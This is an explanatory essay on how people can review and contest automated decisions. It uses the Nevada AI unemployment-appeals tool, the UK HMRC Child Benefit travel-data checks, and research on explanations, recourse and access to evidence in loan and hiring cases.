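# Reviewing automated decisions when people cannot read the full record

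## What is being reviewed, and by whom?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that software largely determines before an official approves it. Public bodies use software to decide on benefits, housing and immigration. Lenders use it for credit, employers for hiring and dismissal, and online platforms for removing posts and closing accounts. Someone who thinks such a decision is wrong can often ask for a review. The review relies on the decision record, which is everything that shows how the decision was made, including the input data, the rules or statistical model, the outputs, the logs and the correspondence. Few of the people involved can read the whole record, and the person most affected by the decision is often the least able to do so.

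### From a fixed rule to a drafted ruling

In the simplest case, the software applies a fixed rule. For example, a benefits office might run a program that stops a payment once a claimant's recorded savings exceed a legal limit. Anyone who knows the limit and the recorded sum can check this decision by hand, so disputes will mostly be about whether the sum is right or whether the limit applies.

A statistical score is harder to redo. The software uses patterns in earlier cases to estimate something nobody can observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay, and the organisation picks a cut-off. Some people will be misclassified even when all the data are correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the example of a young borrower with a high salary who looks safe but then loses her job and defaults.

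The Houston school district in Texas used scores from a method called EVAAS to evaluate its teachers and to end some of their contracts. The private company behind EVAAS treated its code and methodology as trade secrets. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes how twelve teachers and their union sued and won, on the ground that nobody could meaningfully challenge a termination without that information.

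Software that generates text can now draft the decision itself. Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), has adopted a Google-run tool for its benefit appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool processes the hearing material, checks it against state law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. The appeals referee, the state employee who hears the case, must then review and approve the ruling, which can take another 10 to 30 minutes. In tests on old appeals, the tool at times cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director says both faults have been fixed. The contract requires state workers to judge nine out of ten rulings correct, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At the contractual minimum, one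 ruling in ten would be wrong, and the referee would have to catch the error during that review.

So a decision still falls within the definition if a human signs it at the end. The limits of the definition are less clear. Several health insurers say that AI never denies a request for treatment. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a firm that handles medical billing for hospitals and doctors, agrees that this is technically true, but says the software sorts requests into those approved without review and those a clinician examines. Sutter is not neutral, since her clients are on the other side of these disputes. But the sorting would matter even if every clinician were scrupulous, because clinicians can only deny requests that the software hasn't already approved.

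*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines automated decision-making broadly, to include any decision that a person bases even partly on the output of software. A California statute of September 2026 makes a finer distinction, between employers who rely "solely" on a system and those who rely on it "primarily", according to Hunton's summary in *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation* (2026). A workable test for review is whether someone looking for the error would have to examine what the software did.

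### What the record holds, and what it may lack

Much of a decision record is older than the case it concerns. Cobbe and colleagues describe automated decision-making in four stages: commissioning (where managers define the problem, assess likely effects and buy components), model building, the making of individual decisions, and later investigation. Mistakes can occur at any stage. For example, a lender's file on one applicant may be short, and the reason the software weighs a brief credit history so heavily may be in a test report that a supplier wrote years earlier.

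Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the inputs and outcome of a decision, but less often the step in between: which rule somebody applied, to what material, on whose authority and with what limits. The paper's worked cases concern objects, such as a photograph awaiting release, rather than people. But Brandes also examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a public EU database after restricting content or accounts. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder, and a stricter reading of the grading rule would raise the count to 24. The exact count therefore deserves little weight, but on either reading most of the statements lacked the step that somebody contesting the restriction would want to see.

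Brandes separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a record is good enough to check a decision, and whether the decision was right. A full and truthful record of a wrong decision is a good record because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

### Three parties, and why none of them reads everything

The organisation makes the decision and holds the record. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The official reviewer is the employee, panel member or judge who checks the decision before or after it takes effect.

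Even the organisation may lack the full record or be unable to understand it. A supplier can keep the model secret from its customer. The arithmetic inside a machine-learning model may not correspond to any reasoning that even a skilled person could follow. Cobbe and colleagues add another cause, which they call unwitting opacity, where the people who built or ran the system did not think to record something that later mattered.

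The affected person starts with a notice, which is a message about a decision or a question they must answer. The file behind it may be long and use the vocabulary of statistics, benefits law or both, and the time they spend reading it counts toward the deadline for answering. Illness can take up all of that time. A blind person can't read a scanned page if their screen reader can't process it, and someone who speaks the local language well enough to hold a job may still not follow a legal letter in it.

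Even the notice of a decision can be hard to understand. Some of the documents that Indiana's workforce agency sends to unemployed people exist in more than 100 versions, depending on the claimant's circumstances. According to WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents*, staff are using an AI tool to rewrite them so that the decision, amount, deadline and next steps are easier to find, and are looking into more languages. The agency hopes this will reduce phone calls, filing mistakes and appeals, though fewer appeals would be an improvement only if the people who stopped appealing had no case.

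Official reviewers mostly have the training but lack the time. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry with a promotional tone, lists "voluminous" documents and limited staff among the reasons for adopting the appeals tool. Hiring more staff would not have been easy. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, says that appeals need specialists who know both federal and state law, and that the state had a limited number of referees for a large backlog.

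Reviewers also differ in what they have the power to do. In the Australian system that Lyons and colleagues describe, a merits reviewer looks at the facts, the law and the policy and can make a fresh decision. A judge there can only decide whether the process was lawful and, if it was not, send the case back to the original decision-maker. *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* (2024) quotes Nevada's rule that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for that of the appeals referee. If a referee signs a draft with a factual mistake in it, there may be no later reviewer with the power to weigh the evidence again.

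### One refused loan

Marta, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank's software estimates a 0.73 probability that she will repay. The bank lends only above 0.80, so it sends her a notice of refusal.

An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The bank writes to Marta that her credit history is short and her debts are high for her income. That can accurately describe how the software reached its decision and still rest on a false figure. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), the source of the two numbers above, describes an applicant who gets almost the same letter. She understands the refusal but cannot check the data behind it.

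Contesting a decision means arguing that it is wrong and asking for it to change. Marta obtains the figures and sees that the bank has counted a €6,000 car loan that she paid off last year. She sends proof and asks the bank to decide again.

Recourse means the steps a rejected applicant can take to get a different result later, assuming the present decision was correct. The bank might tell her that she would have passed with €5,000 less debt, so she could pay off that much and apply again next year.

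If Marta knows about the erroneous car loan, she can use that last piece of information to see that the error is larger than the gap and therefore decided her case. If she does not know, the same information may lead her to spend a year saving money to make up for a debt that does not exist. Advice on recourse can be harmful when nobody has first asked whether the decision was right.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) say that recourse aims to change a future decision and contesting aims to change a past one. Freiesleben and colleagues say that recourse assumes the decision is valid, while contesting starts from the possibility that it is not. Their formal definitions matter for determining what evidence a person needs. In Marta's case, the two descriptions are equivalent. The second is probably more useful to a designer, because it shows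 that a system can advise people on how to improve their scores without giving any evidence that their current scores are right.

Huang and Grote also point out that developers and the organisation have to show that a model is reliable overall, while the affected person has to find the error in her own case. Telling Marta that the software is right about most applicants therefore doesn't answer her complaint, which is about one applicant.

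Marta probably also ticked a box on the application form to accept automated processing. That consent settles, at most, whether the bank may use the software. She gave it before there was any decision, and she did not agree that a repaid loan still counts as debt. Public argument about the Nevada tool tends to mix consent to the tool with the review of its rulings. State senator Dina Neal objects that the agency is contracting away citizens' rights without their consent or knowledge, and an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, complains that claimants cannot opt out. These may be good objections to the tool, but a claimant who had agreed to it would need just as much access to the evidence if the ruling rested on the wrong law. Opting out would not remove that need either, since a person can also make a wrong ruling.

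### Three design problems

Anyone designing a review process for records like these has to decide what to show first, how to treat people who do not reply, and how to keep the decision open to challenge.

The usual way to order the information is staged disclosure, which presents the most needed information first and the rest in further layers, each available on request. This is difficult because reviewers need different things. Marta needs the debt figure. The official reviewer of her case may need to know which version of the model produced the score, and a regulator may care mostly about the pattern across ten thousand refusals rather than Marta's case.

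Non-response is the absence of a reply by the deadline, whatever its cause. The default outcome is what the process does when no reply arrives, for instance stopping a payment. People who do not reply have not necessarily accepted the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some of them did not know how to appeal or expected no response. Silence also distorts the overturn rate, an obvious measure of how well a system works, because it is the share of contested decisions that reviewers change and so excludes decisions that nobody contests.

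Mentioning the right to appeal in a notice is not enough to keep a decision open to challenge. Stewart lists five points where a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, or a reason without the evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to present it. The appeal body may have no standards for deciding, and even a successful appeal may not lead to a correction.

An organisation could publish everything instead of making these choices. This would help people contest decisions, since no one can challenge an input that stays hidden. The Houston teachers had no real chance to challenge their scores because a company withheld material. But readers of a complete record have no obvious place to start. Cobbe and colleagues draw on research into a "transparency paradox", in which more visibility leaves readers less able to see what matters. Sometimes an organisation buries the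 relevant page on purpose, and sometimes it has not thought about who will be reading. Publishing everything would also expose private information. *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* notes that Nevada's appeal files include tax information, social security numbers and details of claimants' health and families.

Publication, if anything, makes silence harder to interpret. If the bank sends Marta 400 pages and hears nothing, it knows less about her view of the debt figure than if it had sent one page with the figure on it, because she may never have reached the figure. A published file can help keep the decision open by supplying reasons and evidence to those able to read it, which deals with the first two of Stewart's breakdowns. The organisation or the law still has to provide somewhere to take the evidence, standards for judging it, and a correction at the end. Publishing also cannot restore a step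 that nobody wrote down. The platform statements that Brandes graded, for example, were already public.

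## What happened in the UK Child Benefit checks?

Between 2024 and 2026, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran three versions of the same check on Child Benefit claimants. Each version had different letters and different consequences for people who did not reply. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

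Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for a first child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC can accept a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the parent until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad without telling HMRC may keep receiving money for years. HMRC estimated overpayments from all causes at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. It originally estimated that £10 million to £30 million a year went to people who had left the country.

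### From a flight record to a stopped payment

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines send before departure. For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and it returned 4,262 whose records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. The records show intended travel, so someone who cancels at the airport can still have a departure on file, and someone who flies out and comes back by ferry has no return on file. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could be used only to start an enquiry, not to establish where a person lived.

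HMRC staff then removed claimants who had died, had stopped receiving the benefit, were already under enquiry or were working abroad for the government. In the pilot, experienced staff also checked claimants' records in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. If a claimant had kept a UK job during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case without contacting them. This payroll check removed 527 people.

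HMRC immediately stopped payments to the remaining claimants and sent each a letter asking for proof of UK residence within a month. Staff assessed the replies and could ask for more evidence. If a claimant didn't reply, staff ended the claim. The claimant could then request a Mandatory Reconsideration, in which HMRC reviews its own decision, and could appeal after that.

The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC document on why HMRC suspended payments first. According to the document, this would protect public money and have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", so the missing money was in effect part of the notice.

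The pilot led to 3,656 enquiries, and HMRC found 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this higher rate as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 1,411 people, nearly two in five, had their payments stopped while they were entitled to them.

HMRC had earlier given MPs an even higher figure for the pilot. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises a November 2025 letter in which HMRC said nearly three-quarters of enquiries had found non-compliance. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. Reversals on that scale would reduce a rate of 71% to 61%, so successful challenges probably explain most of the difference.

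### What changed after the pilot

The first rollout began in August 2025. By the time the rollout paused at the end of October, HMRC had received 40,537 matches and opened 23,794 enquiries. Three parts of the process had changed.

HMRC employees had decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Nobody carried out a formal risk assessment, and no single senior official was responsible for the intervention. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a slightly different reason in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying the change was meant to streamline the process as it grew. Either way, a claimant with a UK job would now lose the payment weeks before the check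 could help them.

The travel window had grown from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The longer window made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after the supposed absence. A parent could also get a letter in 2025 asking for the return tickets from a journey in 2021.

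HMRC had also changed the letter for anyone whose record showed travel to the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some families who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on the UK's departure from the EU, and HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. It wrote a 14-page form with 73 questions, 32 about the claimant and child, 27 about the claimant's partner and 14 about "habitual residency". It sent this form to all EEA travellers, whatever their nationality, without testing it or consulting its own customer service specialists. Travellers to other places got a seven-page form with 18 questions, and those who had been away for less than eight weeks could sign a declaration and skip the rest.

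These changes made each other's effects worse. Suppose a hospital worker in Belfast flies from there to Málaga for a week and comes home through Dublin. The Home Office has a record of her departure but not of her return. The National Audit Office describes this route. In the pilot, HMRC would probably have checked her payroll record and closed the case without contacting her. In the first rollout, it would have stopped her payment and sent her a form with 27 questions about her husband, because a few of the other people who had flown to Spain might have moved there. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 residents of Northern Ireland and eventually confirmed that 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. The pilot had little chance of revealing this problem. Jonathan Athow, an HMRC director general, told the Treasury Committee that it had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland.

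HMRC had expected the checks to catch some eligible people, and predicted in its equality assessment that they would face a "small additional administrational burden". In practice, it stopped their payments and asked them for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. The Detail describes one family that had never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

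HMRC says that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries, suspend payments and end claims. That is probably true in the sense that an employee took each step. But without the payroll check, the remaining early checks removed only 5% of the matches, so the employee who suspended a payment had little evidence beyond the match itself. The suspensions therefore fit the definition of an automated decision used here. The terminations are harder to classify. Staff had to interpret any evidence a claimant sent, but if nobody replied, they had the travel record and any findings from the late payroll check.

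### The repairs of October and November

HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week in August and then increased the pace sharply in September. By mid-October, HMRC could tell from the number of calls from claimants that something was wrong. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before it stopped.

HMRC then ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and by mid-November had restored 5,327 payments without asking the claimants for anything. Other claimants could confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. HMRC apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored.

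It is hard to establish how much harm the suspensions did, because HMRC had no direct measure of claimants' experience and could not calculate how long people had waited for their money. HMRC cites a low level of complaints and the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people by April 2026. Both are weak evidence, because the complaints figure covers all Child Benefit compliance work and HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show loss or distress. HMRC also answered over 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout.

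### Who was eligible?

By April 2026 the 23,794 cases stood as follows, in the figures of the National Audit Office:

- HMRC had confirmed 9,010 claimants (38%) as ineligible.
- It had confirmed 8,829 (37%) as eligible.
- The payroll check had removed another 5,327 (22%).
- The remaining 628 (3%) were still open, mostly because the claimant had asked for a reconsideration.

According to the National Audit Office press release, "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That number apparently excludes the people whom the payroll check cleared, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. Including them brings the total to about 14,200, or 59%. In the pilot, the equivalent share was 46%, and over a quarter of those people had avoided a suspension because of the payroll check.

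HMRC attributes the lower rate of ineligibility in the rollout to the telephone calls. The National Audit Office thinks the calls probably lowered the evidence threshold, and HMRC says its second payroll check was less robust than the pilot's. Some people in the eligible group may therefore have left the country.

The ineligible group may also be too large, because it can include people who never replied. In January 2026 Marks told the committee that about 5,600 enquiries remained open because the claimants had not responded to letters or phone calls, and that HMRC "deemed" them to have left the country. He said confirmed non-compliance was just under 5% and that he expected it to settle between 30% and 50%.

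Those January figures were wrong because HMRC had counted cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Marks (2026) gives a corrected table in a later letter to the committee, with 10,000 cases open at the end of December. The number of people who had not replied by then is therefore also uncertain.

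The table also shows that HMRC closed about 9,500 cases in January and February, roughly nine out of ten of them as ineligible. Before that, it had found only 8% of closed cases ineligible. One would expect this rise if staff were ending claims as the extended deadlines ran out, but neither HMRC's table nor the National Audit Office's separates people whose evidence failed from people who sent none. The overall ineligibility rate settled at 39%, within the range Marks had predicted. But the process treats families who do not reply as ineligible, so the rate could have reached 39% even if some of these families were still living in the UK.

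It is also impossible to say how many eligible parents gave up because of the 73 questions. The form changed at the same time as the payroll check, the travel window, the staff and the number of cases, so comparing the rollout with the pilot cannot isolate the form's effect. Comparing reply rates for the long and short forms within the rollout would have been more useful, although the two groups of travellers may have differed in other ways. HMRC could not easily extract the data on who had received which form, but it believes most people got the long one.

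### The redesigned process

The second rollout began in March 2026. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in the match, so fewer people who fly out and return another way should appear not to have returned. HMRC has put the payroll check back at the start. It also removes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, children born after the absence, and claimants it already knows to be eligible under international agreements. The payroll check still does not help self-employed people, because PAYE does not cover them.

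HMRC writes to the remaining claimants and keeps paying them while they have a month to reply. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payment, writes again and gives them another month before deciding whether to end the claim. Claimants can still ask for a reconsideration and then appeal, as before.

| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) | Second rollout (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
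| Payment stops | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| First form | 5 pages, 14 questions | EEA: 14 pages, 73 questions. Elsewhere: 7 pages, 18 questions | 6 pages, 15 questions |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July |
| Ineligible, as a share of closed enquiries | 61% | 39% | Almost half of about 650 |

HMRC still uses the 73 questions, but only as a follow-up for people whose first answers suggest that the Withdrawal Agreement may cover them. This is a small example of staging questions instead of disclosures. Everyone else fills in the short form, which has a place for people who did not travel as planned, and sends bank statements and travel documents. Since April 2026 they have been able to do this online.

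The Detail reports that advice groups complained about unclear deadlines in the new letters and the continuing demand for bank statements. One group called a month "quite a tight turnaround" because letters from HMRC can take weeks to arrive. The second month partly addresses this objection, but a family whose first letter arrives late may still lose a payment before it has had a fair chance to answer.

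HMRC started with 50 enquiries a week, had a separate team check the handling of every case, and followed up letters with calls and texts. It moved to 100 a week in the second half of April and must have gone much faster after that to reach almost 4,100 by 27 July. Marks compares the new ineligibility rate of almost half with the first rollout's 39%, and says that the changes to case selection raise the rate. But the 39% counts people whom the payroll check cleared after suspension, while the second rollout's figures leave such people out. Without them, about half of the first rollout's closed cases were also ineligible (9,010 of 17,839). So the early results don't yet show better targeting beyond what the payroll check alone achieves. They may also change a good deal, because HMRC had closed only about one case in six, and in the first rollout the findings of ineligibility came late.

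The clearer gain is that eligible people who reply in time keep their payments while HMRC checks their claims. That would be worthwhile even if the share of ineligible claimants did not change.

Parliament is still examining the case. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported in November 2025 that Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, had called the removal of the employment checks a "costly error". The Public Accounts Committee has also opened an inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which took written evidence until 3 July 2026.

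HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had assumed for the year. In his September letter, Marks accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations, including one to monitor claimants' experience alongside compliance. He also expects the five-year savings to fall short of the original estimate of about £350 million. HMRC proposes to recover some of the difference by lengthening the travel window, this time deliberately and with a safeguard against opening enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began.

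## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

Suppose a parent cancelled a flight at the airport and HMRC later stopped her Child Benefit. To show the mistake, she would need to know which departure was on file and have proof that she never left. She would not need to know how the Home Office matched the records. Lyons and colleagues left open what type of information would let someone contest an automated decision in general. Later work suggests that people often need only about this much information, although this depends on what has gone wrong.

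### Three versions of one decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define three versions of a decision. One is the normatively correct decision, which matches the fact the organisation wants to know but cannot observe. For example, a bank would lend to everyone who will repay and refuse everyone else. "Normative" here refers only to the organisation's own principle, which may be a bad one.

The bank can't know whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on features, which are recorded properties such as income and debt. It also sets a threshold, τ, based on how much risk of a mistake it accepts. The epistemically correct decision is to approve an applicant if p(x) > τ, where x is her true features and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays.

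The actual decision is the one the bank's software makes. The software has only an estimate of the probability, p̂, and the features on file, x̃, so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. The actual decision can therefore be wrong because of the model, the file, or both.

Tomas, a second invented applicant at Marta's bank, earns €3,400 a month, but a clerk typed €2,400. The model scores him at 0.73, below the threshold of 0.80, so the bank refuses him. With the correct income, the same model would score him at 0.84.

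If the model is accurate for people with Tomas's true features, the epistemically correct decision was to approve him. The bank refused him, so its decision is epistemically contestable. Nobody can know yet whether it was also normatively wrong. If the score is accurate, about 16 in 100 applicants like Tomas will default, and he may be one of them. Even if he does default, he should have got the loan under the bank's policy when he applied.

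The bank can hardly object to the assumption that the model is right, because it uses the same model to refuse people. So Tomas can contest the refusal without understanding the model, but he has to see the income on file, prove the correct one, and get the bank to run the model again. He needs the new run because if the corrected score were 0.78, the refusal would still stand even though the file had been wrong.

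Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can find fault with a decision. The table lists them from the strongest grounds for overturning the decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact the organisation cares about | Overruling evidence that the software did not consider |
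| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the person's true features support | Wrong feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some similar set of features | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar set of features | LIME, combined with a correct intuition |

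They prove that an epistemically contestable decision always has a wrong decision nearby, which requires an inaccurate estimate nearby. But the proof assumes that the file is correct, and Tomas's file isn't. Even if the bank's model were perfect for every possible applicant, his refusal would still be wrong, and a method that examines only the model would miss the error.

### Grounds for reversing a decision

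Freiesleben and colleagues think wrong feature values, as in Tomas's case, are one of three grounds on which an organisation should reverse its decision. Values can be wrong because someone has changed jobs, a credit history lists a debt twice, or a court judgment belongs to another person with the same name. Applicants rarely notice these errors because they usually know only the features they entered themselves.

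Another ground is overruling evidence, meaning facts the software did not use. A student whose school accuses her of cheating might produce her drafts and her essay's version history. HMRC's cases include both kinds of mistake. The records for the parent who cancelled her flight showed a departure that never happened. For a parent who flew out and came home by ferry, every entry was true, but the travel data did not include the evidence that could have settled the matter, such as a payslip.

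A theorem supports considering more evidence. If each prediction is the best possible from the features available, decisions based on more features are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on fewer. But in practice, a bank has no model that can score a letter from a new employer, so the applicant has to argue how much the letter should change her chances, and a person at the bank has to judge.

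The remaining ground for contesting a decision is predictive multiplicity, where models that perform about equally well on test data disagree about the same person. The models differ because training involves some arbitrary choices, including the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Then 30 models are wrong if she should be refused, and 70 are wrong if she should be approved, so a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

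This lower limit is always the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50% and cannot, on its own, show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It seems a better reason for a person to take a fresh look at the case than for an automatic reversal. The bank also has to train enough models. If the true split is 70 to 30 and the bank trains only five, there is about a one in six chance that all five will agree and the applicant will hear that there was no dispute.

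Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, may already entitle people to all this evidence. But the article they rely on gives people a right to contest only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a decision might not be covered if an employee was involved.

### Why explanation methods find only errors nearby

Many methods explain a model by changing its input and recording how the output changes. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as €5,000 less debt. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) tries many inputs close to the person's own, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and reports which features raise or lower the score for inputs like these. Anchors looks for conditions under which the decision stays the same for nearly all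 nearby inputs.

People can compare the explanation of a decision with their own rules of thumb. They might expect, for instance, that nearly identical applicants will get the same decision, or that a higher income won't hurt an application. If the explanation conflicts with one of these rules, the model looks wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers and found two decisions that conflicted. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Borrowing 38 more should not turn a bad risk into a good one, so at least one of the decisions is wrong. The mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the bank could fix its model by refusing both requests. The model was right about 68% of test applicants, which is worse than the 70% it would have got right by approving everyone.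 The example therefore illustrates a conflict but doesn't show how often a competent lender's model would produce one.

A toy case, adapted from theirs, shows how the decision about a person can be correct even when she finds an error in the model. The only feature, x, equals the true probability of repayment, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model mistakenly doubles x when it is below 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.2 gets a score of 0.4, and the bank rightly refuses her. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have passed with x = 0.26, where the model's score is 0.52. She has found a real error, but the error is that the model would approve an applicant at 0.26, who should also be refused.

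LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose the toy model gives a score of 2 − 2x when x is above 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.6 gets 0.8, and the bank rightly approves her. LIME's output shows that a higher x lowers the score. The score moves in the wrong direction, but the model still makes the right decision about her and everyone whose x is within 0.1 of hers.

The Anchors example used a simpler model, which refused all 83 training applicants who wanted a long loan and fell into certain categories of checking account. Ten of these applicants also met a rule of thumb under which their savings should have been enough. The applicant whose refusal prompted the analysis was a good risk according to the data, so the model was wrong about her. The conflict between the pattern of refusals and the rule of thumb could not have proved this, because it showed only that the model was wrong about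 someone like her.

All of this assumes that the rule of thumb is correct, and sometimes it isn't. A lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, or to be cautious about a very high income, which may come from unstable self-employment.

### Reopening a case or overturning it

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, but they set a lower standard of evidence. They distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the first. To contest a decision, a person only has to show a serious possibility of error.

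By that standard, a nearby error might be useful after all. A lender that learned about the 38 would have good reason to look at the refusal again. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere. If nearly every rejected applicant could find one, the errors would not help a lender decide which cases to review first.

A counterfactual is more useful when it concerns a feature that the organisation should not have used. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The second fact gives him grounds to demand a review even if the model accurately predicted how well he would do in the job. This does not really contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately left discrimination and other ethical objections aside.

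However, Kenji may never learn the fact he needs. Software that searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision may report only the year of experience. An employer with something to hide could also choose the least embarrassing explanation. Checking one characteristic at a time is not enough either, because a model may reject someone who is neither white nor male, still reject them if only their race or only their sex is changed, but accept them if both are. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would require checking 1,023 combinations of changes.

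For a factual error, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing the person the record and asking whether it is right. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong ratio of debt to income for her. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the ratio and a value that she already met. Tomas also needs a chance to check his record, and the two papers agree on this.

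### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart compared the value of explanations and evidence in actual disputes. The study focuses on explanation without evidence, one of the five points of failure described earlier, because most existing rules require only an explanation.

The sample contains 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, in areas including hiring, housing, criminal justice and public benefits. Stewart counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment or injunction for the challenger, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among the resolved cases, challengers with full or partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access in 1 of 11. The one success without access was a dispute with California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass account lockouts after a public outcry.

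Explanations seemed to make little difference. Among challengers with access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had explained itself in detail, vaguely or not at all. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

Stewart makes no causal claim from these figures and says that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and challengers may drop a case when the evidence disappoints them. The figures also depend on one researcher, who did all the coding. When that researcher recoded 50 of the cases two weeks later, 47 got the same rating for access, which shows that the researcher was consistent but not that someone else would agree.

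The coding rule may also have produced part of the result. In borderline cases, it counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, and as having none if they could make only a general one. A case could therefore enter the access group because it was well argued.

The paper's counts differ slightly. Another of its tables puts the success rate without access at 1 of 13, and the cases listed in the appendix come to 1 of 14. The gap is large on any of these counts, but the list gives a bigger reason to doubt that access explains it. The failures without access include three cases against Uber and Lyft that ended because of arbitration, and two complaints on which the US Federal Trade Commission took no action. Better evidence might not have helped any of these challengers. Some of the successes, such as Amazon's audit of its own hiring tool, are little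 like one person's appeal.

The survey supports the claim that challengers who win have usually seen some evidence, but it doesn't show how many more would win if everyone had access. Access to evidence isn't always enough to win. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

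### Testing the system with changed inputs

Seeing the file won't help someone whose data are correct but who suspects the model is at fault. Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation" for such cases. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the model version used. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see how the score changed. The organisation could keep the model's internal workings private, but it could no longer choose which changes the person heard about.

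In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 on a hiring model with a passing threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises the score to 0.58. She would still fail, but the change could count under a separate rule if it moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points.

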